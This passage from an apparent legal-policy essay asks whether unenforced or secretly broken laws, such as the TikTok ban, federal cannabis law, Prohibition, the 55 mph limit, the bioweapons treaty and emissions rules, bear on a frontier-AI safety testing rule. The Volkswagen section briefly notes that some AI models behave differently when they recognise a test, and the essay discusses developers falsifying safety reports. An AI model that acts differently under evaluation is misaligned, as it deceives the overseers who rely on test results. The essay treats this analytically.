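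The TikTok sale closed on 22 January 2026, one day before the last suspension ran out, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). TechInformed reported that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15 percent of the new American company, and that ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. The Act treats a company as foreign-controlled once such a stake reaches 20 percent. It also bars cooperation with the old owner on the video recommendation algorithm, which critics of the deal allege ByteDance still owns. Trump had already declared the plan a "qualified divestiture", the Act's term for a sale that satisfies it.

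So the government now says that the companies are obeying the Act, not that the Act has been suspended. Government lawyers reasoned similarly in July 2026 about a separate ban on TikTok on government devices, concluding that it no longer applied. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridiculed their reading of the word "owned". But lawyers reinterpret a statute only if they think it still binds someone.

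### Declining a case and suspending a statute

No prosecutor can pursue every violation, and American courts rarely question which cases prosecutors choose. The president's lawyers could also cite plenty of precedent for broader policies of non-enforcement. The Obama administration declined to enforce some cannabis laws, delayed parts of its own health insurance law and held off deporting people who had entered the country illegally as children.

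The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith argued in *Trump's Continuing Illegal Refusal to Enforce the TikTok Ban* (Executive Functions, 2025) that the TikTok orders were unlawful. Earlier presidents had mostly appealed to limited resources and priorities among cases, whereas Trump simply disagreed with the statute. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court denied that the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed includes a power to forbid their execution. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), it left room for courts to intervene when an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its responsibilities. Goldsmith admits that nobody has drawn a precise line between discretion and abandonment, but he thinks these orders crossed it, especially because they also tried to remove the companies' liability.

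Bondi argued that the Act, properly read, does not intrude on the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs. The Supreme Court had decided only the free speech question, so no court has rejected that argument. But it is weak, because Congress anticipated that a president might want more time and allowed 90 days on strict conditions. That provision would be pointless if he could take a year without conditions.

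Lon Fuller's complaint about officials who do not act on the declared rule fits the suspension, but Bondi went further in her letters, telling companies that the conduct the statute forbids was lawful. A regulator would be suspending enforcement of the testing rule if it said it had no time for cases this year, and would be doing what Bondi did if it wrote to a developer, "You have released an untested model and have not broken the rule."

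### Whether the promise binds the next administration

The government has five years to bring a case under the Act. For services a company provided on 19 January 2025, that period ends in January 2030, a year after the next president takes office. For services provided in the last days before the sale, it ends in January 2031. A new Attorney General would therefore have one to two years to act on the old breaches.

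The companies would answer that the government had told them they were safe. American courts sometimes accept this defence, which lawyers call *entrapment by estoppel*. Rozenshtein explains the doctrine, drawing on the legal scholar Zachary Price. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after officials led them to believe they had a right to refuse. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), it protected demonstrators whom the police had told where to stand. Officials in both cases had indicated that the conduct was legal. Lower courts have usually refused to protect people who relied only on a promise not to prosecute, even where the result was harsh, because otherwise a president could suspend any statute by promising not to enforce it.

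That distinction explains the odd wording of the letters, since courts disregard "we will not sue you" but sometimes honour "you have committed no violation". But a defendant must also have relied on the assurance reasonably. Apple and Google could afford excellent lawyers, and they removed the app on the first day, which suggests that they understood the Act. Trump's first order also ended with a standard clause denying that it created any enforceable right.

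The promise to give up claims "irrevocably" is harder to assess. Bondi based it on her authority to settle the government's litigation, but in a settlement each side normally gives something up, and her letters mention nothing that Apple or Google gave. Bob Bauer, in Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban*, doubts that companies should be confident of their defences, but expects that a later administration would probably have more attractive things to do than fight them over a popular app. The companies' legal position seems poor, and the practical risk is probably small.

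### Who could take the government to court

Federal courts hear a case only from someone with *standing*, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Wanting the government to obey the law is not enough, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that private parties generally cannot demand someone else's prosecution. TikTok's competitors might have shown an injury, but neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, sued, as Axios' *TikTok lawsuit* (2026) noted. Alphabet was itself relying on the suspension of enforcement.

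Shareholders have gone to court instead. In June 2025 an Alphabet investor sued in Delaware for company records about compliance with the Act, according to *Alphabet Investor Sues Company For TikTok Docs* (Perera, 2025). In March 2026 two software engineers with shares in Alphabet and Meta sued Trump and Bondi, and a former ByteDance employee who had lost his job later joined them. They want a federal appeals court to declare the extensions and the sale unlawful and to order the investigations that the Act requires. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government replied that they had sued after the 90-day deadline and that a fall in the value of one's shares does not give standing. In July the court left that question to the judges who will hear the whole case, which was still pending in mid-November 2026.

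California's SB 53 has a similar weak point. If the state's Attorney General announced a suspension of enforcement, a careful developer could not sue a careless rival for the penalty. A legislature worried about this could give competitors or the public a right to sue, though that would lead to more lawsuits, some of them meritless.

### Cannabis after the 2013 memorandum

Congress banned cannabis in 1970 by placing it in Schedule I, the strictest category of the Controlled Substances Act. Voters in Colorado and Washington State legalised recreational use in 2012. On 29 August 2013 the Deputy Attorney General, James Cole, sent federal prosecutors a memorandum telling them to concentrate on eight priorities, such as preventing sales to children and profits for gangs, and otherwise to leave cannabis mainly to states that regulated it strictly. Cole wrote that his guidance gave nobody a legal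 defence. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew it on 4 January 2018 and let local federal prosecutors decide again which cases to bring.

The withdrawal made less difference than the industry had feared. Federal courts sentenced 3,381 people for cannabis trafficking in the 2016 financial year and 383 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rescheduling Medical Marijuana* (2026). Those figures include smugglers and illegal growers, so they do not measure how prosecutors treated licensed shops, but they show no sign of a crackdown after 2018.

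Congress has also suspended some enforcement, but only for medical cannabis. Every budget since the 2015 financial year has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws. This rider limits prosecutions but removes no liability, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court let defendants invoke the rider but warned that if Congress restored the money, prosecutors could charge them for conduct up to five years old.

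Meanwhile the ban still raised cannabis sellers' taxes. Section 280E of the tax code denies deductions to any business that traffics in drugs on Schedules I and II. Suppose a shop sells cannabis for $1 million after paying $600,000 for the stock and $300,000 for rent and wages. Its profit is $100,000, and at the 21 percent corporate rate an ordinary shop would owe $21,000. The cannabis shop can subtract the cost of its stock but not the rent or wages, so it owes 21 percent of $400,000, which is $84,000. Harborside, a large dispensary in California, argued in the US Tax Court that the IRS could not collect this tax after federal prosecutors had abandoned an attempt to seize the premises. The court disagreed in 2018.

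Banks that served cannabis businesses faced a separate risk, because handling the proceeds of a federal drug crime can be money laundering, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In 2014 the Treasury told banks that to serve these businesses they had to investigate each one and keep filing reports of suspicious activity, even on those that fully complied with state law. Many banks turned them away, and those that accepted them generally charged for the extra work.

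Judges disagreed about whether to enforce private agreements involving cannabis. In 2012 an Arizona court refused to make a Colorado dispensary repay $500,000 in loans, because the money was for a federal crime. Four years later a federal court in Colorado would not let an insurer use the same argument to escape a policy it had knowingly sold to a cannabis grower. The Colorado Supreme Court gave the clearest answer on whether the federal ban was still valid law in *Coats v. Dish Network* (2015). A state statute protected employees from dismissal for "lawful" activities outside work. Brandon Coats, a quadriplegic man who used medical cannabis at home, lost his job after a drug test. Although there was no realistic prospect that anyone would prosecute him, the court held that his use was not lawful because federal law still prohibited it.

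### The partial change of 2026

On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved cannabis covered by a state medical licence to Schedule III, which permits medical use. Section 280E's ban on business tax deductions no longer applies to those sales. The department also encouraged the Treasury to consider relief for earlier years, which would be unnecessary if the ban had already lapsed. Recreational cannabis stays on Schedule I, so selling it remains a federal crime even in the 24 states that allow it. A hearing on moving the rest began at the end of June, and the Drug Enforcement Administration had filed its final brief by 9 November (Angell, 2026, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*).

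Medical marijuana businesses still have to register with the DEA to become federally legal. By late October the agency had approved more than 900 applicants in seven states and rejected others in at least six states and Washington, D.C. (Angell, 2026, *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections*). In late November an appeals court blocked new restrictions the agency wanted to place on applicants (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules*). Hundreds of licensed medical sellers sought federal approval even though they had had little to fear from prosecutors for a decade.

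### How much the companies' caution proves

Most of these firms and banks treated the unenforced statute as something that could still hurt them, and gave up business to reduce the risk. Apple and Google lost several weeks of downloads. Akamai warned its investors that there was "no assurance that we will not be exposed to liability". But Oracle and Akamai went back to serving TikTok within a day, and from February 2025 all the major providers did what the Act forbade for most of a year. Bauer suggests that they may also have feared the president's anger if they turned down his offer. ByteDance eventually sold most of the American business, although nobody can say how much of that was due to a law with a suspended penalty and how much to bargaining between governments.

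Their caution is also poor evidence of whether an unenforced law is still valid, since Holmes's bad man would have asked for the same letters in case a later Attorney General sued. The Harborside and Coats decisions are better evidence, because the judges based their rulings partly on the ban when no prosecution was expected.

Both statutes carried large penalties, and most of the companies had expensive lawyers. The far smaller fines in SB 53 would probably prompt much less caution from a frontier developer. Two episodes from one country also cannot show how often a suspension ends in a sale, a partial repeal or nothing.

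These statutes are least informative about case C, where nobody outside the company can detect a false report. Anyone could see that TikTok was back in the app stores. Dispensaries operate openly, so the tax office knew whose deductions to refuse and banks knew which customers to turn away. If a developer files a false safety report, its bank and insurer can't tell it from an honest one, so they have no reason to charge the developer more.

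## Laws broken openly and laws broken in secret

A cannabis dispensary breaks federal law openly, whereas an AI developer that falsifies a safety report tries to hide it. This difference may affect whether the law survives. Americans openly broke the national ban on alcohol and the 55 mph speed limit, and the country eventually repealed both. The Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty against biological weapons and Volkswagen secretly broke American limits on exhaust fumes, but both rules are still in force.

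### Alcohol during Prohibition

From January 1920 the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating drink. The Volstead Act, which Congress passed to carry out the amendment, applied the ban to anything containing more than half a percent of alcohol. Neither made drinking itself a crime.

Official figures for alcohol consumption had come from taxes on legal sales, so they stopped when legal sales did. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption in the missing years from records that reflect heavy drinking, such as deaths from cirrhosis, admissions to mental hospitals and arrests for drunkenness. They measured how these records varied with consumption in years with good figures, then used that relationship to fill the gap. By their estimate, consumption first fell to about 30 percent of its earlier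 level, then rose to 60 or 70 percent within several years. It stayed near that level just after repeal and took roughly another decade to recover fully.

These estimates are rough. Cirrhosis takes years of drinking to develop, but a damaged liver partly recovers when the drinking stops, so cirrhosis deaths reflect a fall in consumption much sooner than a rise. Arrests for drunkenness depend on policing as well as drinking. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, later concluded that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. One of his explanations was that bootleggers avoided taxes and regulations cheaply, so prices may not have risen much. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that separate state bans had little effect on cirrhosis deaths. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues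 instead that Prohibition held consumption down until long after repeal.

Alcohol consumption is also an imperfect measure of lawbreaking, because people could legally finish old stocks, make cider at home or get whiskey on a doctor's prescription. But nobody in this debate doubts that illegal sellers supplied a very large market, or that their neighbours knew about it.

The federal government employed only a few thousand agents to police the whole country and expected the states to help. Maryland never passed an enforcement law of its own, and New York repealed its law in 1923. Some places resembled case A, with too few staff, and others resembled case B, with officials who did not want to enforce the rule. Federal courts still convicted so many people that some judges held "bargain days" on which defendants pleaded guilty in bulk in exchange for small fines.

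The Twenty-first Amendment repealed Prohibition on 5 December 1933. The next day, a federal court in North Carolina called the case of two men charged with liquor offences months earlier. In *United States v. Chambers* (1934), the Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to stop because the courts no longer had power to punish anyone under the repealed ban. Convictions that were already final still stood. Before repeal, defendants did not have this argument, even though people had openly violated the ban for nearly fourteen years.

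Violation was only one reason for repeal, and perhaps not the main one. The *Skeptic* article attributes repeal primarily to changed economic conditions, since in the Depression a legal alcohol industry promised jobs and tax revenue. Some bans also continued after 1933. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) explains that politicians who wanted repeal had to make concessions to get it, which affected how restrictions were lifted afterwards. The amendment left states free to stay dry, and Mississippi did so until 1966. From 1944 the state also taxed liquor sales that its own law prohibited.

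### The 55 mph speed limit

Congress created the national speed limit in January 1974 to save fuel during the Arab oil embargo. The states normally set speed limits, so Congress threatened to withhold federal road money from any state that did not lower its limit to 55 miles per hour (about 89 kilometres per hour). All of them had complied by March.

Drivers slowed down at first. The Transportation Research Board's *55* (1984), a review Congress had requested from the National Research Council, found that the average speed on rural Interstate highways fell from 65 mph in 1973 to 57.6 mph in 1974. Road deaths fell by 9,100 that year, and the review attributed 3,000 to 5,000 of that drop to the limit. But drivers gradually sped up again once fuel was plentiful.

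In 1978 Congress began requiring states to show how many of their drivers obeyed the 55 mph speed limit. Sensors in the road recorded the speeds. A state where too many drivers exceeded the limit could lose up to 5 percent of certain road grants, and later up to 10 percent. Congress planned to tighten the standard every year, but in 1981 it instead fixed the permitted share of speeders at half.

| Year | Share of drivers allowed over 55 mph under the 1978 law | Share allowed after the 1981 change | States where more than half exceeded 55 mph |
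|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 60% | – | 23 |
| 1981 | 50% | 50% | 21 |
| 1982 | 40% | 50% | 30 |
| 1983 | 30% | 50% | 37 |

On these figures 37 states should have been in trouble for 1983. All 37 adjusted their data and appeared to comply.

The largest adjustment was for faulty speedometers, and most states used a formula devised by California. It counted every driver above 60 mph but only half of those between 55 and 60, on the theory that the other half did not know they were speeding. In California in 1980, 61.7 percent of drivers exceeded 55 and 27.4 percent exceeded 60. Adding half the difference, about 17 points, to 27.4 gives an official figure of 44.5 percent, which was below the threshold.

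The reviewers thought this adjustment should be dropped. Speedometers err in both directions, so some drivers speed without knowing it, while others mean to speed but are driving at 53. If the two groups are the same size, as the federal formula assumed, they cancel out and the figure needs no adjustment.

States could also subtract a margin for sampling error, which was fair in itself but rewarded them for measuring badly. Texas had about 100 monitoring stations and could subtract 3.12 points, while Virginia had about 36 and could subtract 7.7. With this adjustment alone, Virginia would have passed with 57.7 percent of its drivers speeding, and Texas would have failed with 53.3 percent. In 1982, Nevada reclassified some rural highways as urban, which gave more weight to slower traffic and reduced its figure from 51.2 percent to exactly 50.0. A few years later its figure was 49.9 percent,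 according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bucking the 55 m.p.h. speed limit*.

Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, visited monitoring sites in six states for *Highway Safety* (1988). One site in Maryland lay between two sets of traffic lights. One in New York was in a residential area where the posted limits were far below 55 mph, and a tree hid its only 55 mph sign. Police in Vermont and Maine had parked patrol cars beside the monitors during measurement, and federal officials threw out the data from those sessions.

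Maryland's experience was the most discouraging. Its police issued about 170 speeding tickets in 1984 for each mile of road with a 55 limit, roughly twelve times the national average, and the state still failed the test. With federal approval, it then drew a new sample of roads and moved ten of its monitoring sites to allow for hills and congestion, and in 1986 it passed. Enforcement did work in Vermont, which got back into compliance by issuing more and heavier fines and putting the governor in advertisements, but this cost more than moving monitoring sites.

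The federal government rarely carried out its threat to withhold money from states. GAO's *Speed Limit 55* had warned in 1977 that doing so might backfire because the states would resent it. Segal (1987), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reported that Arizona would lose $510,000, the first loss of funds by any state under the compliance test. Some legislatures also weakened the rule. Nevada cut its penalty for driving at up to 70 mph to $5 plus court costs, and Oklahoma stopped recording minor violations where insurers could see them.

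Few people hid any of this. The states also reported their unadjusted figures, and the federal government published them. The limit shows that officials can record a rule as obeyed even when public figures show that people are breaking it. The same could happen with the testing rule if developers can choose their own tests and thresholds, as they may in California.

The national 55 mph speed limit remained law even though many drivers ignored it. On 1 July 1986 Nevada posted a limit of 70 mph on a 33-mile stretch of Interstate 80. About sixty seconds later a federal official threatened to withhold the state's highway money, and the new limit lapsed, as the Nevada statute provided. Nevada sued, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the national limit in *Nevada v. Skinner* (1989). The judges considered whether Congress had the power to impose the limit and did not treat the number of drivers who ignored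 it as relevant. The Transportation Research Board's *Managing Speed* (1998) reports that 76 percent of vehicles on rural Interstates exceeded 55 mph in 1986.

Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural Interstates in 1987 and repealed the national limit in 1995. By June 1998 every state except Hawaii had raised its limits. Yet 76 percent of Americans supported the national limit in a 1982 poll, and Segal reports that 66 percent still did in 1986. Many drivers evidently broke a limit they thought other people should obey.

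### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on these weapons in 1968, and the United States gave up its own programme in 1969. According to Leitenberg's written testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the British draft also banned research and provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

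At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Several factories were ready to start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The programme violated the treaty from the day the treaty came into force in 1975.

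Outsiders had one good chance to discover the truth in 1979, when an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons laboratory, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists, who could not investigate on the spot, disagreed for years about whom to believe. According to the Jamestown Foundation, President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that a military laboratory had caused the outbreak. This is an example of case C, because even with dozens of people dead, the evidence did not prove a breach.

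Proof of the programme came in October 1989, when the director of one of the main Soviet laboratories defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with Moscow on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. An *Izvestiya* headline about his ban that April read "This Means Work Was Under Way", as listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*.

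Leitenberg records no penalty. The West responded mostly with diplomatic pressure and money to convert the civilian laboratories to peaceful work. Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its military sites as well, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014. The breach may therefore have continued, since no outsider can say whether or when the programme ended. Russia officially maintains that it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*.

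The episode also shows how an unverifiable rule creates suspicion. Before the treaty existed, the FBI and the US Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence through a double agent. After 1969, some of it claimed that America was secretly continuing its own weapons programme. The messages stopped in 1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception did not cause the Soviet expansion. But Soviet planners who believed the messages would have had no way to check them. An AI developer that hears a rumour about a rival's test results is in much the same position.

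From 1995 governments tried to repair the treaty by negotiating a protocol under which countries would declare their relevant facilities and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk, and the negotiations collapsed. These two objections are hard to satisfy together, because inspectors who are more likely to find a weapon also see more trade secrets. The convention still had no independent inspection body in November 2026 (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

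### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American law limits new cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. It also bans "defeat devices", which weaken a car's pollution controls in normal driving. Manufacturers run most of the tests themselves and report the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of them. This arrangement is much like the testing rule.

Volkswagen could not make its new diesel engines meet the emissions limit while keeping the performance and convenience it had promised customers. It installed software that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, so the reported results were accurate measurements but worthless as evidence of how much the cars polluted in use.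 Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

The cars went on sale in the United States in 2008. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagens and a BMW around California with emissions-measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that paid for the work, expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones. One of the Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both passed emissions tests in a state laboratory. The researchers published their results in 2014 without accusing anyone of fraud.

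Volkswagen told regulators for more than a year that its diesel cars' high emissions had a technical cause, and it recalled cars for a software update that did little. In September 2015, after California and the EPA threatened not to approve its 2016 models, it admitted using software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. This was in addition to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back cars and compensate their owners. Oliver Schmidt, a manager, was sentenced to seven years in prison.

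Better detection does not fully explain these penalties, because Europe had much of the same evidence earlier. In 2011 the European Commission's own research centre published road measurements of diesel cars that emitted several times the permitted amount. The measurements did not prove fraud, since a car can pollute more on the road for innocent reasons, but they were a good reason to investigate. European law also banned defeat devices, and most of the affected Volkswagens were in Europe, but national authorities did not look for the software until the Americans had found it. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018, and the EU added road tests to its approval procedure.

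### Why the rules had different fates

In the two American cases of open breach, courts treated the rule as law until the legislature removed it. This supports the distinction between validity and efficacy, and Hart's theory in particular. It is not surprising, though, because American courts generally reject desuetude, the doctrine that a law can lapse through disuse, and both rules were still partly enforced by police who ticketed speeders and federal agents who raided bars.

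The openly broken rules were dropped and the secretly broken ones stayed. Part of the reason must be that people can campaign only against burdens they know about. Open violation also causes problems for officials. States that might lose road money because of their drivers had a reason to lobby Congress. But the Soviet programme put no pressure on anyone to amend the treaty because, as far as the public record showed, nearly everyone was obeying it.

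People who lie about breaking a rule also tend to endorse it. Gorbachev denied that his country had a weapons programme rather than claiming that the treaty had lapsed, and Volkswagen blamed its engineering. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state that defends a breach by claiming an exception confirms the rule rather than weakening it. A false denial has a similar effect. This is also why courts that accept desuetude require open violation.

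Public disapproval of the prohibited conduct may explain both why violations of the two surviving rules were secret and why the rules lasted, in which case secrecy itself did little to protect them. The ban on biological weapons binds governments and the emissions limit binds a small number of manufacturers, whereas Prohibition and the speed limit affected the daily habits of millions of voters. No politician could win votes by promising to allow biological weapons or more air pollution. Violators are most likely to hide breaches that the public would condemn, and the public is unlikely to want rules against such conduct repealed. The speed limit only partly fits this explanation, because it kept majority support while most drivers broke it.

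Both explanations predict that the testing rule would probably stay in place. Most people would condemn a company that lied about whether its model could help make a weapon, so developers that lied would hide it. Developers might openly ignore a duty to run expensive tests that nobody thinks useful, as many drivers ignore the speed limit.

The evidence that punishment follows detection is much weaker. Volkswagen was punished in the United States, and late and less severely in Europe, but in Leitenberg's account the Soviet Union was not punished at all. Volkswagen had to deal with California's regulators and courts if it wanted to keep selling cars there, while no court had comparable power over the Soviet Union. An AI developer is far more like Volkswagen in this respect, at least if it has staff, money or customers in the country that made the rule.

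The choice of cases is also unavoidably biased, because historians can study a secret breach only after somebody has revealed it. The Soviet programme violated the treaty for about seventeen years before Moscow admitted it, and Volkswagen sold the affected cars for about seven years. Both came to light partly by luck, the first through a defector and the second through a study with a different purpose. These cases show that a secret breach can come to light and lead to punishment, but not how often that happens, because nobody knows how many others were never discovered.

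Open breach does not always lead to repeal. West Virginia's reporting duty for gold buyers ended in 2003 without being repealed, after buyers in Fayette County had openly ignored it for about twenty years. Many old laws against fornication and cohabitation, by contrast, stayed on the books for decades after people stopped taking notice of them, as legislators had little to gain from voting on them. Open breach seems to lead to repeal mainly when the rule still costs someone influential money or causes them trouble.

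The military clauses of the Treaty of Versailles fit neither half of the pattern. After the First World War, they limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and barred the country from having tanks or an air force. During the 1920s, Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed this cooperation in December 1926, and former chancellor Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in the German parliament two weeks later. The Allies imposed no penalty and withdrew their arms inspectors from Germany the next month, as they had already agreed.

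In March 1935 Adolf Hitler stopped hiding Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and announced that the country had an air force and would bring back conscription. The League of Nations condemned him, but that June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a much larger navy than the treaty allowed. Nobody formally repealed the treaty's military clauses, but within a few years no government was trying to apply them. After the Second World War, the Allied prosecutors at Nuremberg still included breaches of the treaty in their case against the surviving German leaders.

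## Experiments and surveys on rules with weak or no sanctions

History rarely shows what people would have done without a rule. American drivers slowed down when the 55 mph limit began in 1974, but fuel was also scarce, so researchers had to estimate how much of the change the limit had caused. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving a rule to some people and not to others. Experiments can measure a rule's efficacy but cannot settle whether it is valid. But someone who says that an unenforceable testing rule is not law "in any meaningful sense" often means that developers will behave exactly as they would have without it, and experiments bear on that claim.

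Legal scholars such as Cass Sunstein use the term *expressive function* for a law's influence on behaviour apart from its penalties. People may obey because they take the law as a sign that the conduct it forbids is wrong, or because they expect their neighbours to obey and to think badly of anyone who does not. A developer might follow the testing rule for either reason even in case B, where an official has promised not to enforce it.

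### Small fines in the laboratory

Economists often study cooperation with *public goods games*, in which each player earns more by keeping money but the group earns most if everyone shares. *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyran and Feld, 2002) used one to compare rules with weak and strong penalties. Each member of a group of three received 20 points and could put any number into a common pot. Every point in the pot paid half a point to each member. Each player ended with 20 points if everyone gave nothing and 30 if everyone gave everything. But whatever the others did, a player earned 10 points more by giving nothing than by giving everything.

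Some groups played under a rule that required each member to give all 20 points. Anyone who gave less lost either 4 points, which is too little to outweigh the gain from giving nothing, or 14, which is enough. The experimenters imposed the rule on 42 students at the University of St. Gallen and let another 60 vote in their groups on whether to have it. Everyone played anonymously and knew the game would not be repeated, so nobody could build a reputation. The table gives the average share of their points that players contributed.

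| Rule | Imposed by the experimenters | Decided by vote |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 30% | 22% after a group rejected the small fine, 15% after it rejected the large one |
| Fine of 4 points | 38% | 64% |
| Fine of 14 points | 93% | 96% |

The large fine worked whether the experimenters imposed it or the players voted for it. The small fine had no clear effect when imposed, since the difference between 30 and 38 percent could easily be chance. Contributions were much higher in groups that had voted for it. Players who voted for the small fine gave 62 percent when it passed and 17 percent when it failed, and players who voted against it gave 68 and 23 percent. The data therefore do not support the explanation that cooperative people both vote for such rules and obey them.

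How much players gave seems to have depended on what they expected of each other. They expected the other two to give about a quarter of their points if neither had supported the rule, and nearly all if both had. Tyran and Feld conclude that people tend to obey a rule with weak sanctions if they think most others will. They add that expectations can also reduce cooperation, as when a rule is publicly rejected.

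The experimenters used neutral words, such as "deduction" for the fine, which may have understated the effect of a real law. A more important difference from the testing rule is that they saw every contribution and took the 4 points every time, so they studied a light penalty that nobody could escape. In case C, the penalty may be heavy but is never imposed, because no outsider can detect a false report.

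Galbiati and Vertova (2007), in *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, came closer to separating a rule from its penalty. They put 108 students at the University of Siena into groups of six and gave each student 20 tokens. They told the players that the rule required a minimum contribution of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, and changed only this number between sessions. Each player had a one in twelve chance of being checked. A checked player lost 1.2 tokens for every token below the minimum and gained 1.2 for every token above it. On average, this raised the return from giving a token by only 0.1 tokens, whatever the minimum was, so a selfish player would always give nothing.

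Contributions still differed significantly depending on the stated minimum. The minimum changed how much students expected others to give, and how much they were willing to give for any given level of contributions by others. Galbiati and Vertova infer that a rule can change how much people want to cooperate as well as what they expect. However, they ran only one session for each minimum, so they cannot entirely rule out that something peculiar to a session affected the results.

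A testing rule has to work for years, and the results from repeated games are less encouraging. Galbiati and Vertova (2008), in *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games*, found that a higher required minimum raised contributions, but that a stated obligation alone could not stop them from falling over time. An unexpected increase in the minimum revived contributions temporarily, while a reduction did not affect the decline. In later games, Galbiati and Vertova (2014), in *How laws affect behavior*, found that obligations had a sizeable effect even without incentives, and that they sustained cooperation strongly when combined with incentives too weak to make contributing profitable. If this holds outside the laboratory, an understaffed regulator that checks the occasional developer, as in case A, may achieve much more than one that checks none, as in case B.

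In an experiment reported in *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010), legal sanctions partly replaced informal pressure, as players put less effort into punishing each other. Mild laws still left the group better off, because more people complied and enforcement cost less.

### The Swiss duty to vote

Outside the laboratory, researchers can sometimes learn what effect a weak rule had by observing what changes when a legislature repeals it. In 1951 five Swiss cantons (states) required citizens to vote and fined those who did not, usually 1 franc. Four abolished the duty and the fine at different times, and Schaffhausen kept both.

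Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, compared turnout across all the Swiss cantons in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, controlling for lasting differences between cantons, national trends, population, age, education and unemployment. Turnout fell by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points when a canton abolished the legal duty to vote. The fine of about one franc is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Funk also found that postal voting, which spared voters an inconvenience far greater than the fine, did not noticeably raise turnout. She concluded that people had been voting because of the duty itself.

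The average depends heavily on one canton. Turnout fell by 16 to 18 points in Aargau and by less in St. Gallen and Thurgau, with no clear effect in Zurich. In St. Gallen, turnout had dropped sharply before abolition, so abolition may have been a result of falling turnout as well as a cause. When Funk allowed each canton its own long-term trend, only the effect in Aargau remained clear, although she cautions that this method leaves very little variation to measure. Aargau was also where most people still voted when the duty ended. The law may have supported an existing habit of voting, so ending it would have had less effect where many citizens had already stopped.

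The Swiss duty was also easier to enforce than the testing rule would be. Officials knew exactly who had not voted, and the yearly bill reminded people of the duty, which Funk thinks may have helped to keep the norm strong. Eight other cantons had a duty to vote with no fine, but she did not use them to measure the effect, partly because their citizens might have forgotten the duty. Her study is therefore good evidence that a token penalty can matter, but much weaker evidence about a rule with no penalty. A regulator with few staff could send a similar reminder by writing to every developer each year to ask for its test report.

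### Fines that people treat as prices

Zurich raised its fine for not voting from 1 franc to 10, and Funk's data suggest that this lowered turnout. She thinks some citizens felt guilty about staying home when the fine was a token, but felt free to do so once they were paying a real amount. Almost all of this evidence comes from one canton, so she treats it as speculative.

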